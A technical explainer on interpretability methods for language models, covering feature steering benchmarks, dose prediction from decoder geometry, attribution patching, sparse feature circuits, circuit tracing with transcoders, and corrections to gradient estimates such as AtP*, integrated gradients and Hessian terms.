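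Filtering by output score improved steering even among late-layer features, so the score reflects more than layer depth. The average number of logit-lens tokens in each steered text rose from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some improvement is to be expected, because the output score is based on the same tokens that this measure counts.

### Results on AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. It rates steered text on whether it contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, and combines the three ratings. Arad and colleagues ran it on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, dropping features with output scores below various thresholds:

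| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method trained on examples of the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

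The researchers report a two- to threefold gain, but that compares their filtered features with AxBench's original figures. Their unfiltered features already scored much higher than those figures, perhaps because the researchers sampled different instructions or because the model grading the text was inconsistent. Compared with their own unfiltered features, filtering nearly doubled the score at layer 20 and raised it by about a fifth at layer 31.

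The comparison with other methods also gives the filtered features an advantage. Each feature in the benchmark is paired with one concept, so removing a feature removes its concept from the average, while the other methods were scored on every concept. Even so, steering with the filtered features scored only about half as well as asking the model for the concept.

The output score is a useful filter, but it still requires a small intervention that uses one neutral prompt, one very large dose and one predicted token. Scoring a dictionary of 16,384 features takes 16,384 short forward passes. This is far less computation than the 13 million completions in the steering sweep estimated earlier, though the logit lens needs no forward passes at all.

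This method can also produce false negatives. A feature that suppresses tokens or directs attention may have a large effect but a score near zero. The same is true of an early feature that affects the output through later layers, because its logit-lens tokens may have little to do with what the model writes. The neutral phrase causes a similar problem for features that need a particular context. For example, a feature that makes the model refuse harmful requests has no such request to act on after "In my experience,".

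### Predicting the dose from decoder geometry

Even a feature that steers well needs the right steering strength, and finding it normally requires testing many values. Khan and colleagues asked whether the arrangement of decoder directions could predict this strength in advance. If two unit-length decoder directions have a cosine similarity of c, adding α units of one also moves the activation by αc along the other. Steering a feature with many close neighbours therefore moves the activation along their directions too. If those neighbours promote the same behaviour, a lower strength should be enough.

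For each feature, they measured the highest cosine similarity with any other feature and the average similarity with its 50 nearest neighbours, which they call neighbour density. They then steered with doses of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 on 100 safety-related prompts. The required dose was the smallest that raised the model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points.

The table shows how neighbour density correlated with the required dose among features that reached the threshold. AUROC is the probability that the geometry ranks a feature needing a dose of 3 or less ahead of one needing more; guessing would give 0.5. R² measures how well a regression on the geometry and activation measures predicted the dose for features not used to fit it.

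| Model and layer | Depth | Rank correlation | AUROC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | −0.288 | 0.610 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | 77% | −0.435 | 0.686 | −0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | −0.512 | 0.736 | 0.047 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | −0.125 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | −0.546 | 0.822 | 0.025 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | −0.327 | 0.723 | −0.698 |
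| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | −0.188 | 0.653 | – |

Features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need smaller doses. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features also pointed more toward refusal, as the explanation predicts. But an R² near zero means the regression was hardly better than guessing the average dose, so the geometry can suggest which features to try first but not what dose they need. The coarse grid of doses partly explains the poor fit. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold needed a dose of 2, 3 or 5, which left little variation to predict.

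The method worked less well in deep layers. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, steering made the text incoherent and the correlation was no longer statistically significant. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of the 100 features never reached the threshold, and the regression predicted less accurately than guessing the average. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation disappeared among features that reached the threshold, and features with closer neighbours were less likely to reach it.

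The phrase search described earlier is another weakness, because it caught only 57.5 percent of refusals. Khan and colleagues argue that these errors weaken the correlations, so the true relationship is probably stronger. That would follow if the errors were random, but they varied with the dose. The search agreed with an independent judge on 78 percent of completions overall but on only 50 percent at the highest dose. If some features also produce polite refusals without the usual phrases, their required doses will look too high, which could raise or lower the correlations.

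Khan and colleagues first chose features that were more often active on the safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then kept those that changed the model's output when steered. The correlations therefore describe features that had already passed a small causal test. Among these features, neighbour density predicted the required dose better than one more steering run did. In the larger dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, the required dose had a correlation of −0.435 with neighbour density, but only −0.339 with the change in refusals at a dose of 1.

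The same geometry may also cause side effects that the researchers haven't yet measured. If a feature needs only weak steering because its neighbours change with it, the steering may also alter whatever else those neighbours affect.

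## Estimating every feature's effect from one gradient

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature on a given prompt. Unlike activation statistics, it accounts for how the later layers respond to a feature, and unlike the logit lens, it takes the prompt into account. Attribution patching estimates an edit's effect by multiplying this sensitivity by the size of the edit.

### From a slope to an estimated effect

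Take one feature at one token and leave the other features in its layer as they are. The output metric F is then a function of a single number, the feature's activation a. If an edit changes a to a′, the Taylor expansion of the metric around its original value is

F(a′) = F(a) + (a′ − a) F′(a) + ½ (a′ − a)² F″(a) + …

where F′ is the slope and F″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Attribution patching keeps the slope term and drops the rest:

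estimated effect = (a′ − a) × F′(a)

Raising a by one unit adds the feature's decoder direction d to the residual stream, so the slope is F′(a) = d · ∇F(x), the same dot product as in the discussion of cost.

The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly between a and a′. Otherwise, for small edits, the error grows roughly with the square of the edit's size, so halving the edit cuts the error to about a quarter. This fits the steering tests by Guo and colleagues, where the estimate was almost perfect for tiny steps and often far off at five times a feature's maximum activation.

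The new value a′ depends on the intervention that the researcher wants to estimate:

| Intervention | New value | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −a (d · ∇F) |
| Mean ablation | The feature's average, ā | (ā − a)(d · ∇F) |
| Patching | The value on another prompt, a* | (a* − a)(d · ∇F) |

Estimating the effects of patching requires a forward pass on each of the two prompts, to record the activations, and a backward pass through the run that would receive the edit. Those three passes give estimates for every feature in every layer that has a dictionary. Zero ablation requires only one forward and one backward pass because it uses a single prompt, as does mean ablation once the averages are available.

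Dupre la Tour and Mossing apply the same idea to their encoder-free version of mean ablation, which resets how far the whole activation vector x extends along the decoder direction (of length 1 here) to its average. With L for the log-loss of the completion and x̄ for the average activation vector, the estimated change in the loss at one token is

δ = −(∇L · d)((x − x̄) · d)

A feature scores high if moving along its direction lowers the loss and the activation extends further in that direction than usual. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average δ over the tokens of the prompt. They then subtract the score for a second completion of the same prompt that lacks the behaviour under study, so that what the two completions share tends to cancel.

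Because the estimate is linear, scores within a layer add up. Nanda points out that a researcher can score a whole attention layer by summing the scores of its heads, and the same works for a group of features in one layer. It doesn't work across layers, because an earlier feature's score already includes its effect through later features. Linearity also means the method can't detect interactions between features. If the output changes only when two features change together, each may have a slope of zero, in which case their summed score is also zero.

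The method also restricts the choice of metric. Researchers often use the KL divergence to measure how much an edit changes the whole output distribution. It is zero if the edited and unedited distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, note that the KL divergence is therefore at its minimum on the unedited run, so its gradient there is zero. The method would then estimate every feature's effect as zero, however large the real effect. Using a logit difference as the metric avoids this problem.

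### Forerunners in network pruning

Multiplying an activation by its gradient is older than research on language model features. Engineers first used it for pruning, which means removing parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. Molchanov and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, wanted to know how much the loss of an image network would change if they removed one of its feature maps, the grids of activations that each filter produces. Their estimate comes from the same first-order expansion. For a single activation, *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives it as

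|L(a) − L(0)| ≈ |a × ∂L/∂a|

Two older pruning methods, OBD and OBS, dropped the slope term and relied on the curvature term, because training drives the loss toward a minimum, where the average slope is close to zero. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, says the return to slopes seems odd at first, but also gives Molchanov and colleagues' answer that the slope can average zero over the data without being zero on each example. If it is 0.3 on one image and −0.3 on another, removing the feature map still changes the loss on both, and taking absolute values keeps the two from cancelling. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reported significant agreement between first-order estimates and the true importance of neurons. The near-zero average slope is less of a concern for interpretability, because a metric such as the difference between two chosen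 logits isn't what training minimized.

Nanda adapted the idea to activation patching, in a project that began at Anthropic with Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. The adaptation introduced a pair of nearly identical prompts, and it estimates the effect of giving an activation on one prompt the value it has on the other, rather than the effect of removing the activation. It is also used to find parts of the model with large effects, whereas pruning removes parts with small ones. Nanda recommends using the method to form hypotheses and narrow a search, then checking the results with real patches. A false negative is therefore worse than a false positive, because the check will expose a shortlisted feature that doesn't matter, but a feature left off the shortlist is never checked.

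### Activation, gradient and attribution

A small example shows how much the possible rankings can differ. Suppose a model is about to name the capital of California, and the metric is the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany". The numbers are invented, and the averages are taken over a set of questions about state capitals.

| Feature | Activation | Slope | Effect of zero ablation | Average activation | Effect of mean ablation |
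|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 10 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 9 | −0.01 |
| California | 2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.76 |
| Sacramento | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.2 |

The punctuation feature is five times as active as the California feature, but it contributes only 0.1 to the metric, while the California feature contributes 0.8. Ranking by activation therefore reverses their order. Ranking by slope puts the Sacramento feature first, although it was inactive and contributed nothing. The ranking also depends on the baseline. Mean ablation would switch the Sacramento feature on slightly and raise the metric by 0.2, which puts it ahead of the punctuation feature.

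The slope alone shows which features would change the output most if turned up slightly, so it is suitable for choosing features to steer with. Attribution is better for explaining an answer the model has already given, because it also accounts for how active each feature was. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who draw this distinction, add that attribution is best computed on completions the model itself produced. Text written by a researcher or another model may have no cause inside the model being studied.

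With a baseline of zero, an inactive feature gets an attribution of zero, even if its inactivity affects the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. When it answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features have zero attribution, although their inactivity is part of the reason it answers. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Patching handles this case better than ablation because a* is then above zero, so the estimate is no longer zero.

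### The comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared these rankings in one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. They used the prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball and computed attributions with a baseline of zero. They also ablated every active feature, so they could compare each feature's attribution with its measured effect.

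Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. Of the five features whose removal mattered most, the one for the Lakers ranked 70th by activation, the one for California 97th and the one for Los Angeles 162nd. Someone reading down a list of the most active features would probably stop long before reaching them. Ranking by activation was still better than chance. At least 162 features were active, so ten picked at random would include, on average, fewer than one of the ten with the largest ablation effects.

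A second prompt gave a similar result. In it, John said he wanted to be alone, and the model was asked how he felt. The metric was the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". Attribution and ablation gave the same top two features, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. After the researchers excluded features that respond to the start of any text, the most active feature was also the one for wanting to be alone. But the next two most active features responded to the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone".

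In these case studies, the correlation between attribution and ablation effects was 0.8. Here too, the authors caution that the Bryant example is somewhat cherry-picked. With some other prompts, both methods mostly found features for the wording of the input or for the coming output, and no interesting steps in between. The authors suspect that the relevant computation in those cases happened before or after the middle layer, the one they studied. This caution is mainly about how much the features explain. Counts from one prompt also can't settle whether attribution predicts ablation, and the later ablation tests by Guo and colleagues, in which gradients nearly always predicted the sign of the effect, are much stronger evidence.

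Syed and colleagues found far weaker agreement when they studied connections between components instead of features. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance in the exact patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large as those effects. The researchers still got useful results by keeping the connections with the highest estimates. On two of three tasks, this matched circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand more closely than ACDC, an automated search that uses exact patching. On the documentation task, running ACDC on the selected connections improved the match further. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that handmade circuits are an imperfect standard, but the result suggests that inaccurate estimates can still rank connections well enough to help find circuits.

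### Sparse feature circuits

A ranking shows which features matter but not how they work together. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used gradient estimates in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to find both the features behind a behaviour and the connections between them. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. Every feature at every token position is a node in a graph, as is every reconstruction error.

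Their main test was subject-verb agreement. In a pair such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", the metric is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The method estimates how much the metric would change if each node took its value from the other prompt, and keeps the nodes whose estimate exceeds a threshold in either direction. It then scores the connection from an earlier node u to a later node v as

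(slope of F with respect to v) × (slope of v with respect to u) × (change in u)

If the two slopes are 0.4 and 0.5 and u changes by 2, the effect through the connection is 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.4. If u also affects v through intermediate nodes, the method subtracts the effects along those paths to avoid counting them twice.

Marks and colleagues treat the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, as a constant when computing gradients. Otherwise, when e is added back to the reconstruction x̂, any change in a feature would change x̂ and e by opposite amounts. Their sum would stay the same, so the computed gradient would be zero for every feature.

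To check the estimates, they computed the exact effects of patching features and errors on 30 of their inputs. They describe the agreement as generally quite good, though the estimates tend to be too low for some effects, especially in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They show the results as scatter plots without a correlation coefficient, so they are hard to compare with the 0.8 correlation from Claude 3 Sonnet. Their experiments use a more accurate variant that takes the gradient at ten points between the old value and the new one.

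They also tested whole circuits by intervention. They set everything outside the circuit to its average and calculated

faithfulness = (F(circuit) − F(nothing)) / (F(model) − F(nothing))

where F(nothing) is the metric with every node at its average. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to account for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half.

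The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Some of the nodes are reconstruction errors, and each error is a whole vector that can carry much more information than a neuron. Removing the errors in the residual stream sharply reduced performance. The researchers also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward, because early features tend to respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences. The 86-node circuit they interpreted by hand for sentences with a relative clause reached a faithfulness of only 0.21.

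A more practical test used a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, its predictions matched profession 61.9 percent of the time and gender 87.4 percent of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender. Marks and colleagues ranked features by their estimated effect on the classifier, inspected those with large effects and ablated the ones that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 percent, and the match with gender fell to 54.0 percent, close to chance. Retraining the classifier after the ablation raised accuracy on profession to 93.1 percent, as high as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

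Removing these features had the intended effect, which is good evidence that the estimates found features that mattered. It doesn't show how many other important features they missed. Pythia-70M is also tiny by current standards, although Marks and colleagues (2025) have since applied the method to Gemma 2 2B.

### Making direct effects exactly linear

If an MLP lies between two features in different layers, the slope between them only approximates the effect of an edit, because the MLP is nonlinear and the slope changes with the size of the edit. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, avoided this problem in GPT-2 Small by replacing the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it uses an MLP's input to predict the MLP's output, as a sum of a few active features. Each transcoder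 feature therefore replaces part of the MLP's computation.

Ameisen and colleagues developed this approach into circuit tracing. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains of features that a researcher has to follow. Two other nonlinear steps remain between features. Attention patterns determine how much information moves from each token to each other token, and normalization rescales the residual stream according to its overall size. The researchers record the attention patterns and normalization factors during an ordinary run on the prompt, then freeze them, treating them as constants.

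With those steps frozen, whatever one feature writes reaches the next feature only through copying, fixed multiplications and addition. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is exactly

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is a fixed weight for that prompt. In the simplest case, with both features at the same token and no attention involved, w is the dot product of the source's decoder direction and the target's encoder vector. Adding up A(s→t) over all sources gives the target's total input. The formula is still activation times gradient, as in attribution patching, but the gradient is now the same for an edit of any size.

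Suppose one source has activation 4 and weight 0.2, so it contributes 0.8 to the target's input. Another source contributes 0.5, for a total of 1.3. Removing the second source lowers the input by exactly 0.5, and halving that source lowers the input by exactly 0.25.

Direct effects no longer give the exact change in the target's activation when its input crosses the target's threshold. If the target is active only when its input exceeds 1, removing the second source leaves an input of 0.8 and switches the target off. Its activation falls from 1.3 to zero, more than twice the direct effect, which also changes everything downstream. Ablation measures the total change in the output, including these downstream changes, so exact direct effects don't add up to an exact prediction of it.

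To rank features by their influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a summary. They take the absolute values of the direct effects and scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Writing M for the resulting table of connections, they add up paths of every length:

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. M covers paths with one step, M² paths with two, and so on. The resulting score shows how strongly a feature connects to the output but not whether it raises or lowers the metric.

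Circuit tracing also takes more computation than attribution patching. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that one backward pass gives the direct effects of all earlier nodes on a single target, so a full graph needs one pass per target. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token. At that rate, a 20-token prompt would need about 2,000 backward passes, though researchers can avoid many of them by starting at the output and tracing back only through the most influential features. Researchers also have to train the transcoders first, and the largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The library that Hanna and colleagues describe supports open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

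### Whether the replacement matches the model

Circuit tracing computes direct effects without approximation error, but in a replacement for the model. If a transcoder produces the MLP's output through a different computation from the MLP's, the graph will describe the transcoder's computation exactly but will be wrong about the original model.

Matching outputs are only weak evidence that the mechanisms match, and here the outputs often differed. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer test model with their largest set of transcoder features, 10 million in total. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers used only ones that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

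When they analyze a particular prompt, they add the transcoders' errors back as constants, much as Templeton and colleagues did with the autoencoder's error. The replacement then reproduces every activation and the output exactly. Because the added constants guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the replacement shares the original model's mechanism. To find out whether the two models respond similarly to a change, the researchers had to intervene on the original.

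In one check, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the output distribution changed. The influence score predicted these changes better than direct effects on the output did, and both predicted them better than activation. In another check, they measured how much ablating one feature changed the activations of later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores, and few pairs of features had a high score but no effect, or a low score but a large effect.

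They also made the same change in the replacement model and the original model and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. After several layers, the directions were much less similar and the sizes differed enormously. The researchers suspect this happened because they froze the normalization, which would have adjusted to the change in a normal run. The graphs are therefore much more reliable about a feature's effects on nearby layers than about its effects many layers later.

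These checks are also easier to pass than they may seem. The researchers also froze attention patterns in the original model, so, as they point out, direct effects were almost certain to appear. That left only the later effects as a real test. In their case studies, they usually changed whole groups of similar features, often set them to the negative of their normal values instead of zero, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

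Even so, some results would be hard to explain if the graphs were badly wrong. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph from Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the first digit and changing the second to the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise against reading too much into the exact digits.

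Freezing attention causes a more serious problem on prompts where choosing what to attend to is the main part of the computation. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The model attends to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt", but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many cases of this kind.

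Ge and colleagues recover some of the missing information by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token that receives attention. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so they do this only for the attention steps that matter in a circuit. Ordinary attribution patching already includes a feature's effect on attention patterns, because its backward pass runs through them. A rough estimate that includes this effect can be more useful for predicting how ablating a feature will change the output than exact direct effects that leave it out.

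## When the gradient estimate is wrong and how it is corrected

Attribution patching goes wrong when the output metric doesn't change linearly over the course of an edit. Underestimates are the more harmful errors because they produce false negatives. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes, saturation and cancellation. They proposed a fix for each and called the corrected method AtP*.

### Saturation

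A function saturates where its curve becomes flat, so that a small change in the input hardly changes the output but a large one may change it a lot. This happens often in attention. Each head uses a softmax to turn the match scores between a query and the keys into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is a sigmoid of its match score s, measured relative to the other positions:

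σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose s is 6 in the clean run, which gives an attention weight of 0.998, and a patch lowers it to 0, which gives a weight of 0.5. The true change is −0.498. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015, about 3 percent of the true change.

In the opposite direction, from 0 to 6, the estimate is too large. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimated change is +1.5, which is three times the true change and exceeds 1, the maximum attention weight. The same pair of prompts can therefore give very different errors for noising and denoising.

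When Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and exact rankings in Pythia-12B, many of the false negatives were keys and queries whose patches changed an attention weight substantially, as saturation would predict. Their repair recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after:

estimate = (w_patched − w_clean) · ∇F(w)

Here w is the list of attention weights for one query. In the example, the change in the weight is now exactly −0.498, and only its effect on later layers is approximate. For a key, the researcher adds up this quantity over all the queries that can attend to it. Recalculating the weights separately for every key would take computation that grows with the cube of the prompt's length, but a more efficient version reduces this to the square. For all keys and queries together, the repair takes less computation than two forward passes. This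 repair removed more of the false negatives among Pythia-12B's attention components than the repair for cancellation did.

The correction requires a known change to a single key or query. A feature in the residual stream can change the keys and queries of many later heads at once, so there is no single softmax to recompute, and the gradient estimate can still miss part of the feature's effect when attention is saturated.

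### Cancellation

If a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in their sum. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01. Direct and indirect effects probably often have opposite signs, since McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of most layers was smaller than the direct effect.

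The repair, GradDrop, calculates the estimates once for each layer of the model, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This removes the indirect effects that pass through the layer. The score combines the results without their signs:

score = 1/(L − 1) × Σ_ℓ |estimate with layer ℓ dropped|

The divisor is L − 1, where L is the number of layers, because dropping the component's own layer removes its direct effect too. Suppose the model in the example has ten layers and the whole indirect effect passes through layer 7. Dropping layer 7 gives 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other eight gives 0.01. The score is 1.08/9, or 0.12, and its closeness to the true value of 0.10 is a coincidence. GradDrop is meant to stop the score from collapsing. The score has no sign, so it can't be used to predict whether an edit will raise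 or lower the metric.

GradDrop takes one extra backward pass per layer, however many components the researcher wants to rank. Limited evidence suggests that it corrects errors caused by cancellation in particular. If direct and indirect effects cancel, the direct effect should be large compared with the total. Kramár and colleagues checked the three most serious false negatives that GradDrop had corrected among MLP neurons. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total in one and 12.2 times in another, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause, indirect effects must have cancelled each other.

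### Averaging the gradient along the path

Integrated gradients, a method that researchers first used to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs, replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the whole path from a to a′:

effect = (a′ − a) × ∫₀¹ F′(a + t(a′ − a)) dt

If only one feature moves, the average slope along the path multiplied by the change in the feature is the exact effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, researchers average the slope over a few points. For the sigmoid, we can split the move from 6 to 0 into three equal steps and take the slope at the middle of each. The slopes at 5, 3 and 1 are 0.0066, 0.0452 and 0.1966. Their average is 0.0828, and multiplying by −6 gives −0.497, very close to the true change of −0.498.

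Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so using ten points for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 passes of each kind per prompt. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang) puts this at about 25 GPU-days for one task. Patching every head exactly takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, integrating one head at a time needs about 30 times as much computation as the exact patching it is supposed to replace. In this form, the method is useful as a standard of accuracy but doesn't save computation.

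Measuring slopes at several steps along the path becomes practical when many activations move together, because the same passes then serve all of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare several versions of this method in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. One version interpolates the model's input between the two prompts, so that every activation changes with it, and then multiplies each activation's average slope by its total change. The result can be wrong if the activation changes unevenly. Suppose an activation stays constant for nine steps, where its slope is 0, and changes by 1 in the tenth, where its slope is 2. The average slope is 0.2 and the total change is 1, so the method gives 0.2. A related method, conductance, multiplies the slope in each step by the change in that step and adds the results, which gives 2.

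Moving everything together also changes what the score means. Take two redundant features, u and v, either of which is enough to produce the output:

F = u + v − uv

Both features equal 1 in the clean run, so F is 1, and ablating either one alone leaves F at 1. If both features move from 1 to 0 together, the average slope is one half for each, so the method assigns each feature half of the total effect. That is a reasonable way to share credit, but it mispredicts the effect of ablating either feature alone, which is exactly zero.

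### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) needs just one backward pass. It leaves the forward pass alone but changes the rules by which the backward pass handles nonlinear steps:

estimate = (a′ − a) × F̃′(a)

where F̃′ is the slope under the changed rules. As Arora and colleagues describe them, the first rule treats attention weights and normalization factors as constants, as circuit tracing does.

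The second rule applies to SiLU, the activation function in the MLPs of many current models, which multiplies its input x by σ(x). The rule treats σ(x) as a constant. At x = 2, the output is 2 × 0.88, or 1.76, so setting x to zero lowers it by 1.76. The ordinary slope at that point is 1.09, which gives a predicted drop of 2.18. With σ(x) held constant, the slope is 0.88 and the predicted drop is 1.76, exactly the actual drop.

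The third rule halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If those quantities are 3 and 4, their product is 12. Shrinking the input to zero lowers the product by 12, but the ordinary gradient estimate is a drop of 24, because it includes 12 for each factor. With these rules and a baseline of zero, the scores in each layer add up to the same total, but individual scores can still be wrong. Relevance patching also treats attention weights as constants, so its estimate for any change to them is zero. It would therefore do even worse than the plain gradient on the saturated attention weight.

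Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked components on 300 pairs of sentences per task and checked the resulting circuits on 40 others. Keeping about 200 MLP neurons and setting the rest to their averages reproduced the model's preference between the singular and plural verb almost perfectly. Relevance patching found smaller circuits of neurons than integrated gradients did with ten backward passes. The gain was slight for features from autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, and there was none for features in the residual stream.

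Their results also weaken the case that Marks and colleagues made, using the same kind of task, for features over neurons. Earlier comparisons had usually measured the output of each MLP, after its last matrix had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and with relevance patching they were as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

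### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the next term of the Taylor expansion, which attribution patching drops. If δ is the change in a component's activation vector, the corrected estimate is

δ · ∇F + ½ δ · (Hδ)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. For a vector with thousands of entries, H would have millions, but only the product Hδ is necessary. To get it, the program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result again. On Pythia-410M, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

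On the sigmoid, the correction changes the estimate from −0.015 to −0.059, which is still far from −0.498. The curve is so flat at 6 that the second derivative there gives little sign of the drop ahead. A multi-step version therefore divides the edit into K equal parts and applies the correction at the start of each:

Σ_k [ (δ/K) · ∇F(x_k) + (1/2K²) δ · H(x_k)δ ]

where x_k is the starting point of step k. If the curvature changes smoothly, the bound on the error shrinks with the square of K. Three steps give −0.449 on the sigmoid, using six backward passes. The simple average of three gradients was more accurate and used half as many.

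The method saves computation only if the same passes serve many components, since correcting one component takes more computation than patching it. Zhang and Wang describe computing one Hessian-vector product for all components at once and reading off each component's part. For component i, that part is

δ_i · Σ_j H_ij δ_j

which includes interactions between i and every other component j. The effect of patching i alone involves only the term where j equals i. The shortcut can therefore give two interacting components a correction that belongs to neither of them separately. For their tests of whole circuits, the researchers computed the scores for each connection in isolation.

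### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models from five families, with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for attention heads, but they also tested MLP neurons and layer outputs. In the name task, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the contrasting prompt swaps the names. In the other two tasks, the model recalls a fact or chooses a year later than the one in the prompt, and the contrasting prompt replaces one early token with a random one.

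The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Gradient | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
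| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

On the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps of the correction removed 82 percent of the error. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the edits were too large for a two-term expansion to approximate. Five steps brought the error only about four points below that of the plain gradient.

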